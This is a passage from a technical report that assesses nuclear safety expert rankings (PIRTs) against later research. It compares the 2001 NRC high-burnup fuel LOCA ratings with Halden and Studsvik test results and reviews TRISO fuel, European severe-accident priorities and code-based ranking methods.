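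Colson and Cooke's own cross-validation used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

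These are strong results, but they compare the methods on the product of calibration and informativeness, which the classical model is designed to maximise. On calibration alone, equal weights did better in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights had the higher product because their ranges were narrower. A regulator who worries mainly about the true value falling outside the range could reasonably prefer equal weights. Much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor, although the data are public.

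The case for scoring experts at all is stronger than the case for any particular weights. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, even though the questions came from their own fields. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly reshuffling the answers among the members of each panel. The reshuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones, so some experts do seem to be better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

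Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their best guesses averaged 533, but the correct number was 200. The median of the experts' combined distributions was close to 200 with either set of weights.

Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as the classical model's and 1.46 times as large as that from combining their distributions with equal weights. Equal weighting therefore removed most of the gap, leaving an error about 13% larger than the classical model's. Even this difference may overstate the benefit of performance weights, because the comparison appears to have used the same questions to set and test them.

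### What PIRTs can borrow

The design that Shekelle and colleagues used would suit a PIRT well. A sponsor could draw two panels at random from a list of nominated experts and compare their shortlists. The number of ratings should not be an obstacle. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery*, three panels of physicians each rated 2,894 scenarios, almost nine times as many entries as the 2004 TRISO panel rated. A shortage of experts is a more serious problem, because three panels of nine need 27 people, and some nuclear specialties may not have that many who are independent of one another.

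A sponsor with too few people for two full panels could split the members into two groups to draw up the list, then bring them together to rate it. The two hospital teams named about 83 different failures between them, compared with 50 each. Merging their lists before the rating would have given each team many more failures to consider, though omitted doses would still have been missing. Hospital teams in Singapore and London worked in roughly this way in *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, carrying out the same FMEA independently and then adjusting it together. The sponsor should also keep the original lists so that others can measure how far the teams agreed. Both hospital teams missed omitted doses, which suggests that the merged list should be checked against operating records before anyone rates it.

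The classical model is harder to transfer because it needs numbers, and PIRT panels vote in words. But nuclear experts can work with it. In the 1990s, the NRC and the European Commission used it to estimate the uncertainty in models of the consequences of reactor accidents, asking experts about matters such as how radioactive material disperses in the air. A PIRT panel could answer similar seed questions about tests that laboratories had finished but not yet published.

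But someone who scored well on those questions would not necessarily judge importance well. Seed questions need measured answers, and the phenomena that most need expert judgment have few measurements. An expert who accurately predicts the results of familiar tests might still dismiss a mechanism that nobody has tested. Abstentions also left so few members of the 2001 fuel panel voting on each phenomenon that a weighted result could have depended almost entirely on one or two people, with weights based on a handful of seed questions.

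A panel could get some of the benefit while weighting its members equally. For each phenomenon on the shortlist, members could give a range for how much it would change the figure of merit, and the analyst could combine the ranges. Later researchers could then compare their test results directly with the panel's numbers.

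## What did later tests show about the 2001 rankings for high-burnup fuel?

After a reactor loses its coolant, the fuel rods keep producing decay heat. At about 800 °C the cladding softens, and gas inside the rod swells the cladding into a balloon that soon bursts. The fuel pellets have already cracked during normal operation. Once the cladding moves away from them, pieces from higher up the rod can fall into the balloon, which is called fuel relocation. Fragmentation is the breaking of the pellets, and dispersal is the escape of the pieces through the burst cladding into the coolant.

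Relocation can concentrate heat where the cladding is thinnest. Suppose a balloon widens the cladding by 50%, so its cross-section grows by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. Bales and colleagues reported that relocated fragments fill between 60% and 85% of the cross-section. If the pellets filled the tube before the accident, each centimetre of the balloon now holds between 1.35 and 1.91 times as much fuel. The cladding's surface area has also grown by half, so each square centimetre carries between 0.9 and 1.28 times as much heat. Relocation can therefore cool this stretch of cladding slightly or heat it considerably, depending on how tightly the fragments pack.

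### A low priority in 1984

Researchers had seen relocation long before the 2001 panel met. The NRC's *Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, and Dispersal During the Loss-of-Coolant Accident* (2012) reviewed more than 90 tests from eight programmes, some of them from the 1970s and 1980s. In one test at the Power Burst Facility in Idaho, the pellets moved down the rod even though they had broken into fairly large pieces. German researchers found relocation at burnups of 8 and 20 gigawatt-days per tonne, in a test series that went no higher than 35. After a test run by Pacific Northwest Laboratory, some burst rods had no fuel left at the rupture.

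In 1984, the NRC assessed the subject as Generic Issue 92, "Fuel Crumbling During LOCA", and gave it a low priority, meaning that the estimated risk did not justify a major review of existing safety analyses. In its 2001 follow-up to the panel's work, the NRC found that the 1984 analysts had assumed the core would keep a coolable shape even if the cladding got hotter than 1204 °C. Most safety analyses do not assume this above that temperature, and the staff concluded that the low priority "may be incorrect".

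### The votes on relocation

The 2001 panel voted on relocation several times because it drew up separate tables for computer analysis of the plant, computer analysis of a single fuel rod, integral tests and separate-effect tests. The first three tables contain these entries.

| Table | What the members rated | High, medium, low | Importance ratio | Known, partially known, unknown | Knowledge ratio |
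|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant analysis | Fuel relocation | 0, 2, 4 | 17 | 0, 0, 5 | 0 |
| Fuel rod analysis | Fuel relocation | 1, 5, 0 | 58 | 0, 6, 0 | 50 |
| Integral tests | Examining the rod afterwards for relocation, bonding and dispersal | 7, 0, 0 | 100 | 0, 3, 2 | 30 |
| Integral tests | Effect of relocation on temperature | 3, 3, 1 | 64 | 4, 3, 0 | 79 |
| Integral tests | Recording when relocation happens | 2, 2, 3 | 43 | 0, 6, 1 | 43 |
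| Integral tests | Measuring dispersal during the test | 0, 5, 2 | 36 | 0, 3, 3 | 25 |

In the panel's ranking of six kinds of separate-effect test, fuel relocation had come last.

NRC staff drew attention to the third entry. Its importance ratio was as high as any in the integral-test table, and its knowledge ratio was the lowest among the highly rated entries there. The staff attributed its much lower ratings in the two analysis tables to "different views of the two subgroups of experts", meaning the working groups for analysis and for experiments.

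This explanation is only partly convincing, because the experimental group's own ratings ran from 100 down to 36, and this group also put the relocation test last. The questions differed at least as much as the people did. The analysts considered how far relocation would change a calculated result. The entry with seven high votes concerned what to examine after a test, and the recorded reason was that this "may be the only way to quantify a potentially significant effect". A member who thought the effect was probably small could still vote "high", because it would be foolish to run an expensive test and not look at where the fuel had gone. Unanimous high votes were also common for post-test examinations, with four of the eight receiving them.

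The experimental group's vote on how relocation affects temperature gave a ratio of 64, close to the rod analysts' 58. Members who voted "high" expected hot spots that would worsen oxidation and make the cladding more brittle. Those who voted "medium" thought that high-burnup fuel would tend to stick to the cladding and stay where it was. The plant analysts had a further reason for low ratings, since a hot spot on one rod is a small local effect in a calculation of the whole reactor.

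The knowledge ratings are harder to defend. Five analysts called relocation "unknown" in the plant table because limited data were available, while six members of the same working group called it "partially known" in the rod table for practically the same reason. The knowledge ratio was 0 in the plant table and 50 in the rod table, although the evidence had not changed.

### What the NRC did next

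The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, was already planning a LOCA test to study, among other things, unexpected fuel behaviour, blocked coolant channels and the collapse of the pellet column. NRC staff had taken no active part in the planning, partly because they thought the test was mainly about relocation, which they considered a low priority. They joined in after the panel's discussions and their own rereading of Generic Issue 92.

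This is good evidence that a PIRT can change a sponsor's mind, since the staff named the ranking as a reason. But the vote that impressed them was largely a vote for examining the rods, and they might have been less impressed if the panel had simply been asked how large the effect was. One panel member, Wolfgang Wiesenack, worked for the Halden project, which stood to gain from greater interest in relocation. The published counts don't show how he voted, though he could not have produced a unanimous result alone.

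Because of the low ratings, the NRC's programme at Argonne National Laboratory included no separate-effect test of relocation, and the staff put off any plans for one until they had seen results from the integral tests at Argonne and Halden. They also asked the developers of FRAPTRAN, the agency's fuel rod code, to consider whether it needed changes to represent the extra heat in a balloon. The panel's analysts may therefore have used codes that did not represent relocation properly to judge how sensitive the results were to it.

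Waiting for the integral tests was reasonable. Nobody had yet tested a fuelled high-burnup rod in the way planned at Argonne, and experimenters would have needed to know what the fragments looked like to test their fall separately.

### What came out of the rods

At Halden, researchers tested a rod with a burnup of about 92 gigawatt-days per tonne. A gamma scan then showed that the rod had lost a great deal of its fuel. The result was alarming, but the burnup was far above the 62 the panel had rated and the 75 to which it had tried to extend its ratings. In a later Halden test, researchers found that the pellet rims had broken up, and they recovered fuel residue when they took the apparatus apart.

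Six tests at the Studsvik laboratory in Sweden provided a more useful comparison, because all six rods burst but only some lost fuel during the simulated accident.

| Studsvik tests | Condition of the fuel | Loss of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 189, 191, 192 and 193 | Very small, sand-like pieces in the samples from 192 and 193 | No fuel left at the rupture |
| 196 and 198 | Large fragments | None during the simulated accident |

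Fuel therefore escapes from a burst rod only if the pieces are small enough to move through the rod and out of the opening. In the tests that the NRC reviewed in 2012, fragments became smaller as burnup rose, and rods filled to a higher gas pressure tended to have wider ruptures. The agency concluded that it could not rule out fragmentation, relocation or dispersal in a LOCA, but it did not expect an imminent safety hazard, because it thought that few rods would burst and that the usual radiation dose calculations were conservative.

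In 2015, NRC staff advised the agency's commissioners that fuel became increasingly susceptible as burnup exceeded 62, and that no immediate regulatory action was necessary. An international programme at Studsvik then added about ten experiments on rods above the US burnup limit, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory added three more. After reviewing the enlarged record in 2021, Bales and colleagues set out the conditions under which each step occurs:

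- Pellets break into fine fragments only above a burnup of about 55, averaged over the pellet.
- Fragments move along the rod only where the cladding has stretched by more than 3%.
- Dispersal requires both of these and a burst, and also depends on the size of the fragments and of the opening.

The tests also showed that the fuel can release a large amount of trapped gas during the accident. In one test, a piece of rod with an average burnup of 70 released as much as 20% of its fission gas. The released gas can raise the pressure in the rod and change when and how it bursts.

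These limits are deliberately cautious, so some fuel above 55 may hold together. The amounts of loose fuel also need to be interpreted with caution, partly because the test pieces were mostly only 25 to 50 cm long. In some programmes, the researchers also shook the pieces gently after the test and turned them upside down to see what else would fall out. They added this fuel to what had escaped during the test and called the total "mobile" fuel. That total shows how much fuel could move, which is more than the simulated accident expelled.

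Members of the 2001 panel had foreseen part of this difficulty. The recorded reasons for their votes included that a single-rod test would overestimate dispersal and that bundles of rods would keep fragments from escaping unrealistically from the balloon.

### Were fine fragments and dispersal in the 2001 tables?

The 2001 tables have no entry for pellets breaking into fine fragments during a LOCA. Entries for several steps that could lead to it or follow from it are spread across three tables.

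| Entry in 2001 | High, medium, low | Recorded reason | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission gas release during the accident | 0, 0, 5 | Fuel too cool to release gas | Up to 20% released at a burnup of 70 |
| Separation of fuel grains by gas pressure | 0, 0, 5 | "Not important for a LOCA" | Fine fragmentation above about 55 |
| Measuring dispersal during an integral test | 0, 5, 2 | Medium: needs to be quantified. Low: nothing to drive the fuel out | Fuel escaped from some burst rods |
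| Size of the burst opening | 6, 0, 0 | Affects blockage, dispersal and relocation | Opening size affects dispersal |
| Grain size of dispersed material, in relocation tests | 3, 1, 0 | None given in the main tables | Fragment size affects dispersal |

The second entry is the closest to the missing one. The panel defined it as grains separating under the pressure of gas bubbles when the cladding no longer holds the pellet together. This nearly describes how the fuel in a ballooning rod might break into sand-like particles. All five voters rated it "low" and called it only "partially known", because there was too little evidence to generalize beyond the cases researchers had directly observed.

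The tables also had an entry for the pellet's rim, where burnup is highest and tiny closed pores hold fission gas between small grains. Five of six voters rated the size of the rim "high", but they were thinking of its effect on power and temperature. The tables therefore covered a gas-filled rim, a way for gas to separate the grains, a burst opening and the size of the escaping pieces. But the panel rated phenomena one at a time, so it did not have to work out what would happen if all of these occurred in the same rod.

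The reason given for the two low votes on dispersal was that there was "no drive to expel fuel". But in the same table, one reason given for rating the gas pressure in a test rod "high" was that the pressure drives ballooning and bursting and, in part, relocation. Gas rushing out of a burst rod could plausibly carry small pieces of fuel with it. The panel revisited conflicting reasons only for phenomena that might lead to significant spending, and dispersal had scored too low to qualify.

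The five medium votes look better in hindsight. The voters' recorded reason was that dispersal would not affect the test itself but might be important for setting regulations, and that somebody needed to quantify it, which the NRC eventually spent years doing. The importance ratio of 36 does not convey this advice.

### How the criterion shaped the ratings

The panel rated a phenomenon's importance by whether it would help fragment the cladding. For the other two accidents it studied, both involving a surge or oscillation of power, it used cladding failure with significant fuel dispersal as the figure of merit instead. Dispersal was an obvious concern in those accidents because hot particles thrown into the water during a power surge can cause damaging pressure pulses.

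For a LOCA, the panel treated fuel dispersal mainly as a consequence of broken cladding. In discussing quench tests, it wrote that cladding fragmentation "determines the risk of fuel dispersal". The NRC reasoned that a core would stay coolable if no fuel dispersed and no cladding fragmented, but only the absence of cladding fragmentation became the figure of merit for a LOCA. The Studsvik tests showed that fuel can leave through a burst opening while the rest of the cladding stays in one piece, so a rod can meet the panel's criterion and still lose fuel.

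A low rating for dispersal was therefore partly a correct answer to the question the panel had set itself, because fuel that has already left a rod is unlikely to break the cladding. If the panel had used dispersal as its figure of merit, as it did for the other accidents, the size of the opening, the size of the fragments and the pressure behind them would all have mattered directly.

The criterion does not justify the low rating for gas release. All six voters in the fuel rod table rated the initial gas pressure "high", partly because it affects when the rod bursts and how much the balloon blocks the coolant. By the panel's reasoning, a large release of gas during the accident should also matter. The five low votes were correct only if little gas came out, which was the reason the voters gave. A test at a burnup of 70 contradicted this.

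A good argument for the narrower criterion, cladding fragmentation, was that laboratories could test it. The panel considered using the loss of a coolable core instead, but found that neither calculations nor experiments could determine when a heap of loose fuel becomes impossible to cool. Twenty years later, Bales and colleagues still did not define how much dispersal would be acceptable. However, the panel could have kept its criterion and added a second rating for dispersal, which would have required another round of votes.

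### The choice of burnup

The burnup that the panel considered doesn't fully explain its omissions. The most dramatic Halden result came from fuel at 92 GWd/t, and the panel's main ratings were for 62, but 62 was the limit on the average for a whole rod. The ends of a rod usually burn less than the middle, so much of the fuel in a rod at that limit is above 62, and most of it is above the 55 at which fine fragmentation may begin. Regulators set the limit, and it doesn't mark a change in how the pellets behave. Bales and colleagues specifically warned against treating 62 as the point where the problem starts.

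Extending the rankings to a burnup of 75 GWd/t added almost nothing. All 51 entries in the table for integral tests are marked "N" for higher burnup, which again meant only that nobody had voted for a change. The entries for gas release and grain separation are also marked "N", although a specialist might have expected both to increase as gas built up in the fuel. Gas release did turn out to increase with burnup.

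At least one member did connect fine material with relocation, but for mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium. A single vote recorded that relocation would have a greater effect on this fuel's temperature because more of the fuel would be fine-grained. Nobody cast a similar vote for uranium fuel at higher burnup.

More data would probably have helped the panel more than a better ranking form. The panel named three earlier programmes of relocation tests, and the German one went no higher than a burnup of 35 GWd/t. Fragments from such tests were mostly large. An expert who extrapolated from them in 2001 was in much the same position as one who extrapolated corrosion data in the 1970s.

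### Which ratings held up?

The panel did its best work on this subject when it considered a separate-effect test of relocation, the test it had ranked last. The members assessed 19 aspects of the specimen, the procedure and the examination afterwards. Six met both cut-offs for the shortlist: burnup, bonding between fuel and cladding, gas pressure, the size of the balloon and burst, the grain size of the dispersed material, and the stretching of the cladding. Bales and colleagues later linked relocation and dispersal to burnup, cladding strain, fragment size and the size of the opening, all of which correspond to entries on that shortlist.

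If the panel had picked six of the 19 entries at random, it would have included those four only about once in 260 attempts. That figure probably overstates the panel's skill, because it is easy to match entries to findings afterwards and some of the choices were fairly obvious. Only three to five people voted on each entry. Still, an experimenter who had followed this list in 2001 would have measured most of the right things, but would have missed the figure a regulator would most want, which is how much fuel stayed in the rod and how much escaped. The members split two against two on whether to record it.

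The panel was also right to advise using high-burnup rods in integral tests in case they revealed something unexpected, as they did at Halden and Studsvik. This advice was about how to deal with ignorance and did not predict what the tests would find.

The 2001 rankings did worst on gas release. All five voters rated it unimportant and "known", which gave sponsors no reason to pay for a test. Grain separation was rated less well known, with a knowledge ratio of 50, but its importance ratio of 0 also kept it off the shortlist.

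The rod analysts' medium votes on relocation itself may have been closest to the truth, because the extra heat can be substantial in a large, tightly packed balloon and negligible in a smaller one. The plant analysts' low votes are also defensible if few rods burst. But the panel underestimated the chance that fuel would escape from the balloon.

### The second panel

The NRC's next panel on high-burnup fuel, convened in December 2023, dealt entirely with fragmentation, relocation and dispersal. In 2001 these phenomena had taken up a few entries in tables mostly about cladding and heat transfer. The 2023 panel also had a literature review on the subject, while the 2001 panel had heard presentations about LOCAs in general and cladding behaviour.

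The change of subject makes it risky to compare ratings line by line. A panel concerned with escaping fuel could rate fragment size higher than a panel concerned with broken cladding, even if both agreed about the physics. A comparison could show that experts had changed their minds only if it used entries that both panels judged against the same outcome. Gas release is a good candidate because the reason recorded in 2001 was a factual claim about temperature that did not depend on the outcome being judged.

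Wiesenack sat on both panels, so they were not independent of each other. He may have made the second panel more alert to what the first had missed, or more inclined to keep the first panel's way of dividing up the problem.

The tests also left questions open for the second panel. Bales and colleagues had declined to quantify the uncertainty in their limits and expected further research to change some of those limits. They also pointed out that, besides knowing when pellets break up, analysts would have to calculate the conditions that each rod experiences in a LOCA, and then what the escaped fuel does in the reactor and its cooling system.

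## How do other rankings compare with later research and with computer calculations?

Researchers have followed up at least two other rankings long enough to compare them with results: the 2004 panel's ratings for TRISO fuel and a series of European priorities for severe accidents, in which the reactor core melts. Some researchers have also calculated rankings with computer codes, which gives a second way to check a panel's rankings.

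### TRISO fuel in the reactor and the furnace

The US Department of Energy began its Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme in 2002 to collect the data that regulators would need to license TRISO fuel. Researchers irradiate the fuel, examine it and heat some of it to accident temperatures. As of 2023, the main results came from the first two irradiations, AGR-1 and AGR-2. A separate experiment, AGR-3/4, included particles designed to fail, so that researchers could track the escaping fission products into the surrounding graphite.

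*Review and Assessment of NGNP PIRTs for TRISO and HTGR Technologies* (Holbrook, 2023) lists the phenomena that most of the 2004 panel rated highly important and less than well known, and summarises the AGR results. It does not update the knowledge rating of each phenomenon, so matching the ratings to the results takes some judgment.

| Concern rated highly important in 2004 | What the tests found | Position in April 2023 |
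|---|---|---|
| Cracking of the inner carbon layer | Cracks came before the silicon carbide failures that researchers examined | Confirmed |
| Attack on the silicon carbide by fission products | Palladium ate through the layer, but only beside cracks in the inner carbon | Confirmed, under a narrower condition |
| Diffusion through intact coatings | Silver escapes readily above about 1,000–1,100 °C, europium and strontium escape in modest amounts, and caesium stays in | Confirmed for some elements |
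| Irradiation history of the fuel element | Silver, strontium and europium released at 1600–1700 °C had entered the element's carbon during irradiation | Confirmed |
| Cracking of the buffer | Common in some samples, with very few failed particles | Reduced |
| Chemical attack by air or water | The programme had not yet heated irradiated fuel in oxygen or moisture | Open |

The upper estimate is that only about one fuel particle in 100,000 failed during irradiation. This low rate held even for fuel in which about 20% of the original uranium atoms had split.

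The rare failures revealed a gap in the 2004 tables. X-ray images showed the same sequence in each failed silicon carbide layer that researchers examined. The buffer shrinks under irradiation and normally separates from the inner carbon layer. Where it stayed partly attached, the shrinkage helped crack the inner carbon. Palladium then attacked the silicon carbide in a concentrated area at the crack and eventually penetrated the whole layer. Researchers never saw significant attack in particles without such a crack.

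The panel had rated the second and third steps of this sequence highly important, but it gave buffer shrinkage only low or medium importance and considered it fairly well understood. One member wrote that "no serious problems surround the buffer layer". Nobody discussed whether the buffer might detach only partly from the inner carbon. The panel gave high importance to the bond between the inner carbon and the silicon carbide, but the bond that caused the trouble was the one between the inner carbon and the buffer.

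The results also partly settle the panel's dispute over palladium. One member expected little damage unless an irregularity concentrated the palladium in one place, roughly as a crack does. The member who rated the attack "high" was right that palladium can destroy the layer.

Buffer cracking turned out to be mostly harmless, since few particles failed even though many had broken buffers. In six AGR-1 samples, between 13% and 35% of particles had a visibly broken buffer. In AGR-2 the proportion ranged from 0 to 86% and was higher in cooler fuel, probably because hotter carbon creeps and relieves its stresses. The panel therefore ranked two neighbouring entries in the wrong order when it placed buffer cracking above buffer shrinkage.

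How serious this mistake was depends on what "important" means. Caesium escapes mainly from particles whose silicon carbide has failed, so a step that leads to this failure strongly affects the release. But the release is tiny, and a regulator who cares only about its absolute size could reasonably call the step unimportant.

The largest unresolved topic is the entry of air or water. In Holbrook's six tables for normal operation and accidents, 62 of the 120 entries concern one or the other. Some older evidence is reassuring, since the accident panel for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant noted that silicon carbide retains fission products well in air at the expected temperatures. But the AGR programme had not yet run the most relevant test for these entries. Researchers were still building the equipment to heat irradiated fuel in oxygen or moisture, and expected to begin the moisture tests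 in about 2024.

Other concerns became less pressing because designers chose a different fuel. The 2004 panel worried about carbon monoxide mainly in uranium dioxide fuel. The AGR programme concentrated on UCO, whose kernels also contain uranium carbide. The carbide takes up oxygen that would otherwise form carbon monoxide. Low failure rates in UCO are therefore weak evidence of whether the panel was right to worry about uranium dioxide fuel.

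The manufacturing ratings are hard to check for a similar reason. The panel rated several properties of the coatings highly important, and the AGR programme then made its particles under close control. If later tests show no trouble from one of these properties, that could be because manufacturers controlled it well or because it was never highly important.

The tests also covered the particles better than the finished fuel. The NRC accepted the AGR-1 and AGR-2 data for use in licensing, but only for UCO particles within the tested ranges. Applicants must show for themselves how much of the fission products the rest of the fuel element retains. The agency's advisory committee warned in August 2020 that putting the particles into a new fuel design could cause kinds of damage that the irradiations had not covered.

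One importance rating outside the fuel has also held up. The accident panel for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant gave high importance and medium knowledge to several aspects of the system that would carry heat away from the reactor vessel without pumps. Argonne National Laboratory later built a large test rig for this system and finished the air-cooled tests in about 2016. In the tests, air sometimes flowed down one chimney while hot air rose through another, and gusts of wind could trigger the reversal. When a heavy gas entered the rig, both the flow and the cooling stopped completely. Given these results, the panel's medium rating for knowledge now looks rather generous.

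### From 916 phenomena to 21 research items

The European exercise, EURSAFE, covered nearly the whole course of a severe accident, from the first debris in the core to the release of radioactive material. *European expert network for the reduction of uncertainties in severe accident safety* (Magallon, Mailliat and colleagues, 2005) describes how twenty organisations reduced a list of 916 phenomena to a research programme.

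Members first voted on each phenomenon's importance to safety, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The definitions combined the size of the consequences with their probability, and a special vote marked phenomena with serious consequences but a low probability. The 2001 fuel panel had left each voter to decide how to treat probability. Three groups considered the primary circuit, the containment building and the source term, which is the amount and make-up of the radioactive release. A phenomenon qualified if its average vote exceeded 2.33 or if it received more than five votes of 3. Any phenomenon with fewer than five votes in total was excluded, whatever its average.

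This left 229 phenomena. Members then voted on knowledge, also from 1 to 3, but with 3 meaning only partly understood. Phenomena that averaged at least 2.3 went on List 1. The groups again discussed those that averaged at least 2.1 or had split the vote into two camps, and put many of them on List 2. List 1 ended up with 57 phenomena and List 2 with 49. These are four of them.

| Phenomenon | Importance: primary circuit | Importance: containment | Importance: source term | Lack of knowledge | List |
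|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidation of metal-rich melts when water returns to the core | 2.46 | 2.58 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 1 |
| Oxidation of mixed-oxide fuel | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 1 |
| Oxidation of the core by air | 2.08 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 2 |
| Natural circulation of gas inside the vessel | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2 |

A high average in one group was enough to qualify, so mixed-oxide fuel was included even though two of the three groups thought its oxidation mattered little. Natural circulation did not average 2.33 in any group, so it presumably qualified through the rule about votes of 3.

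The rules for discarding and rediscussing phenomena avoided two weaknesses of the 2001 panel's procedure. Two votes could not produce a perfect score, and a split vote led to more discussion instead of simply being averaged. But the five-vote minimum could also remove a phenomenon that only three or four people knew enough to judge.

The organisers finally grouped the 106 phenomena into 21 research items, each large enough for a coherent programme.

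### How the European priorities changed

A research network called SARNET took over this work. In 2008 its experts reviewed the priorities, and six issues came out on top:

- cooling a damaged core or a bed of debris with water
- cooling molten core material that is eating into the concrete below the vessel
- steam explosions when the melt falls into water
- the mixing and burning of hydrogen in the containment building
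- the effect of air and other oxidising conditions on the source term
- the chemistry of iodine.

According to the *TA2 Update* (2019) from NUGENIA, the association of nuclear organisations that SARNET later joined, the periodic reviews produced 20 issues of medium to high priority in all. If the two counts describe the same ranking, about 14 issues were in the middle. The difference between this total and EURSAFE's 21 does not show how many issues research had settled, because each review could merge or divide the earlier ones.

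Between 2009 and 2013, 47 organisations worked on the six leading issues. The final report of SARNET's second phase shows how the evidence affected several of these issues.

Later research increased concern about iodine. In the Phébus FP integral tests in France, more of the iodine in the reactor circuit was gaseous than researchers had expected. Separate-effect tests then showed that reactions with other fission products and structural materials could make the gaseous share very high, even at about 400 °C. Seven organisations calculated the iodine concentrations in one containment test, and their predictions for the lower compartment were typically 10 to 100 times too high. People using the same code also got considerably different results. A high importance rating and a low knowledge rating both look justified for iodine.

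By contrast, later research reduced concern about a narrower iodine question. When a reactor changes power or shuts down, iodine can surge from leaking fuel rods into the coolant, which matters if a steam generator tube then breaks. Researchers collected measurements from French, British and Hungarian plants and concluded that this "spiking" carried less risk than they had expected, partly because cladding had improved. They still wanted a better model but no longer considered it urgent.

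Experiments on debris beds showed that water can penetrate and cool them effectively, even when the pieces are small. This reduced the concern but did not remove it, because an operator also needs to know how quickly water cools a bed of a particular shape and depth. It was also reassuring that the devices that remove hydrogen from the containment showed no sign of poisoning by fission products or carbon monoxide, although they had been exposed for only 30 minutes.

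Oxidation by air gained prominence between EURSAFE, which put it on List 2, and SARNET, which included air and other oxidising conditions among its six leading issues. One reason is ruthenium, a fission product that can form a volatile oxide in air. Calculations agreed reasonably well with one set of ruthenium experiments only when researchers assumed that this oxide formed slowly, and they started further tests.

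Lindholm (2014) reported in *Conclusions on severe accident research priorities* that most of the topics selected in 2008 were still of high priority after this work. This does not necessarily show that the experts had identified the right problems. The topics may have remained priorities because they are hard, and the experts who judged the progress belonged to the network that was doing the research.

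 SEAKNOT (2024), a later European project, acknowledged that research priorities had rested mostly on experts' opinions.

The Fukushima accident also shifted the priorities, mainly by changing what operators and regulators most wanted to know rather than through new experimental results. Lindholm reported that research then had to concentrate more on making accident management effective. Van Dorsselaere (2017) described the same change in NUGENIA's 2015 ranking, which emphasised preventing severe accidents and limiting their consequences.

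SEAKNOT is now producing a new PIRT for severe accidents. According to *Looking ahead to severe accident research* (Herranz and colleagues, 2025), the table's figures of merit are the timing, rate and composition of the release of eight radioactive isotopes. Phenomena with high significance and low knowledge get high priority, those with low significance or high knowledge get low priority, and the three remaining combinations get graded priorities in between. When the paper was written, the project had listed the phenomena but not yet ranked them. EURSAFE also judged effects on the primary circuit and the containment, so the two rankings will not be directly comparable.

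### Ranking from the code's point of view

Testing a ranking by experiment takes decades, but a computer code can produce its own ranking in days or weeks. *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis* (Yurko and Buongiorno, 2011) proposed using such a ranking to estimate the uncertainty in a code's results. Analysts have traditionally used an expert PIRT to choose which inputs to vary. Yurko and Buongiorno argued that the analysis should instead be based on the processes that dominate in the code's own representation. Their quantitative PIRT first ranks these processes, and analysts then carry only the uncertainties of the dominant ones through the code.

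A common way to calculate a ranking is to draw random values for all the inputs, run the code many times and see which inputs the result follows most closely. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures this. For each input, the analyst ranks the runs by the input and again by the result, and takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each run. With *n* runs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

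The coefficient is 1 if the result always rises with the input, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation.

In an invented example, cold emergency water enters a hot reactor vessel, and the figure of merit is the lowest temperature of the vessel wall. Each 1 °C increase in water temperature raises this minimum by 0.8 °C, each 1% increase in flow lowers it by 0.6 °C, and each 1% increase in decay heat raises it by 0.2 °C. Six runs give these results.

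| Run | Water temperature (°C) | Flow (% of normal) | Decay heat (% of best estimate) | Lowest wall temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 102 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 30 | 94 | 94 | 76 |
| 3 | 35 | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| 5 | 45 | 106 | 102 | 83 |
| 6 | 50 | 98 | 106 | 92 |

The six runs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 by water temperature and 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 and 6 by wall temperature. The squared differences between these ranks add up to 8, so the rank correlation coefficient is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. The same calculation gives −0.60 for flow and 0.37 for decay heat. Ordered by the size of the coefficient, ignoring sign, water temperature is first, flow second and decay heat third.

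Now suppose the plant controls its water temperature better, so that it varies only from 35 to 40 °C, in one-degree steps. The physics and the other two inputs stay the same, but the narrower range changes the ranking. The coefficient for flow becomes −0.94, and the one for water temperature falls to 0.26, equal to the one for decay heat.

Six runs are far too few for a real analysis, since chance could easily produce a coefficient of 0.77. With 130 runs, chance would rarely produce one above about 0.17 or below about -0.17.

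### Two methods between voting and calculation

In *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (2006), Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh of the University of Maryland proposed a method that relies on expert judgment in both of its steps. First, experts use the analytic hierarchy process to weight the phenomena by importance. Then they review experiments and the code's earlier predictions to rate "uncertainty importance", or how far the code's model of each phenomenon can be trusted. A phenomenon stays on the list only if it rates medium or higher on both scales.

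The two scales correspond to the two factors in the error formula introduced earlier, so decay heat, which is important but well understood, drops out of the uncertainty analysis. The paper gives decay heat a low rank on the second scale to show confidence in the model, but later reverses the scale by defining a high rank as a sign of sufficient knowledge. Anyone applying the cut-off under the later definition would keep the best-understood phenomena and discard the least understood.

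The Maryland group tried the method on a large pipe break in LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho. The group left out the initial conditions because it lacked specialists, and it called the result a demonstration that would need more expertise to confirm. While preparing the demonstration, the group compared several recent PIRTs for the same kind of accident in similar plants and found that they listed quite different phenomena. It considered this a serious problem and suggested that every panel start from a common handbook of phenomena.

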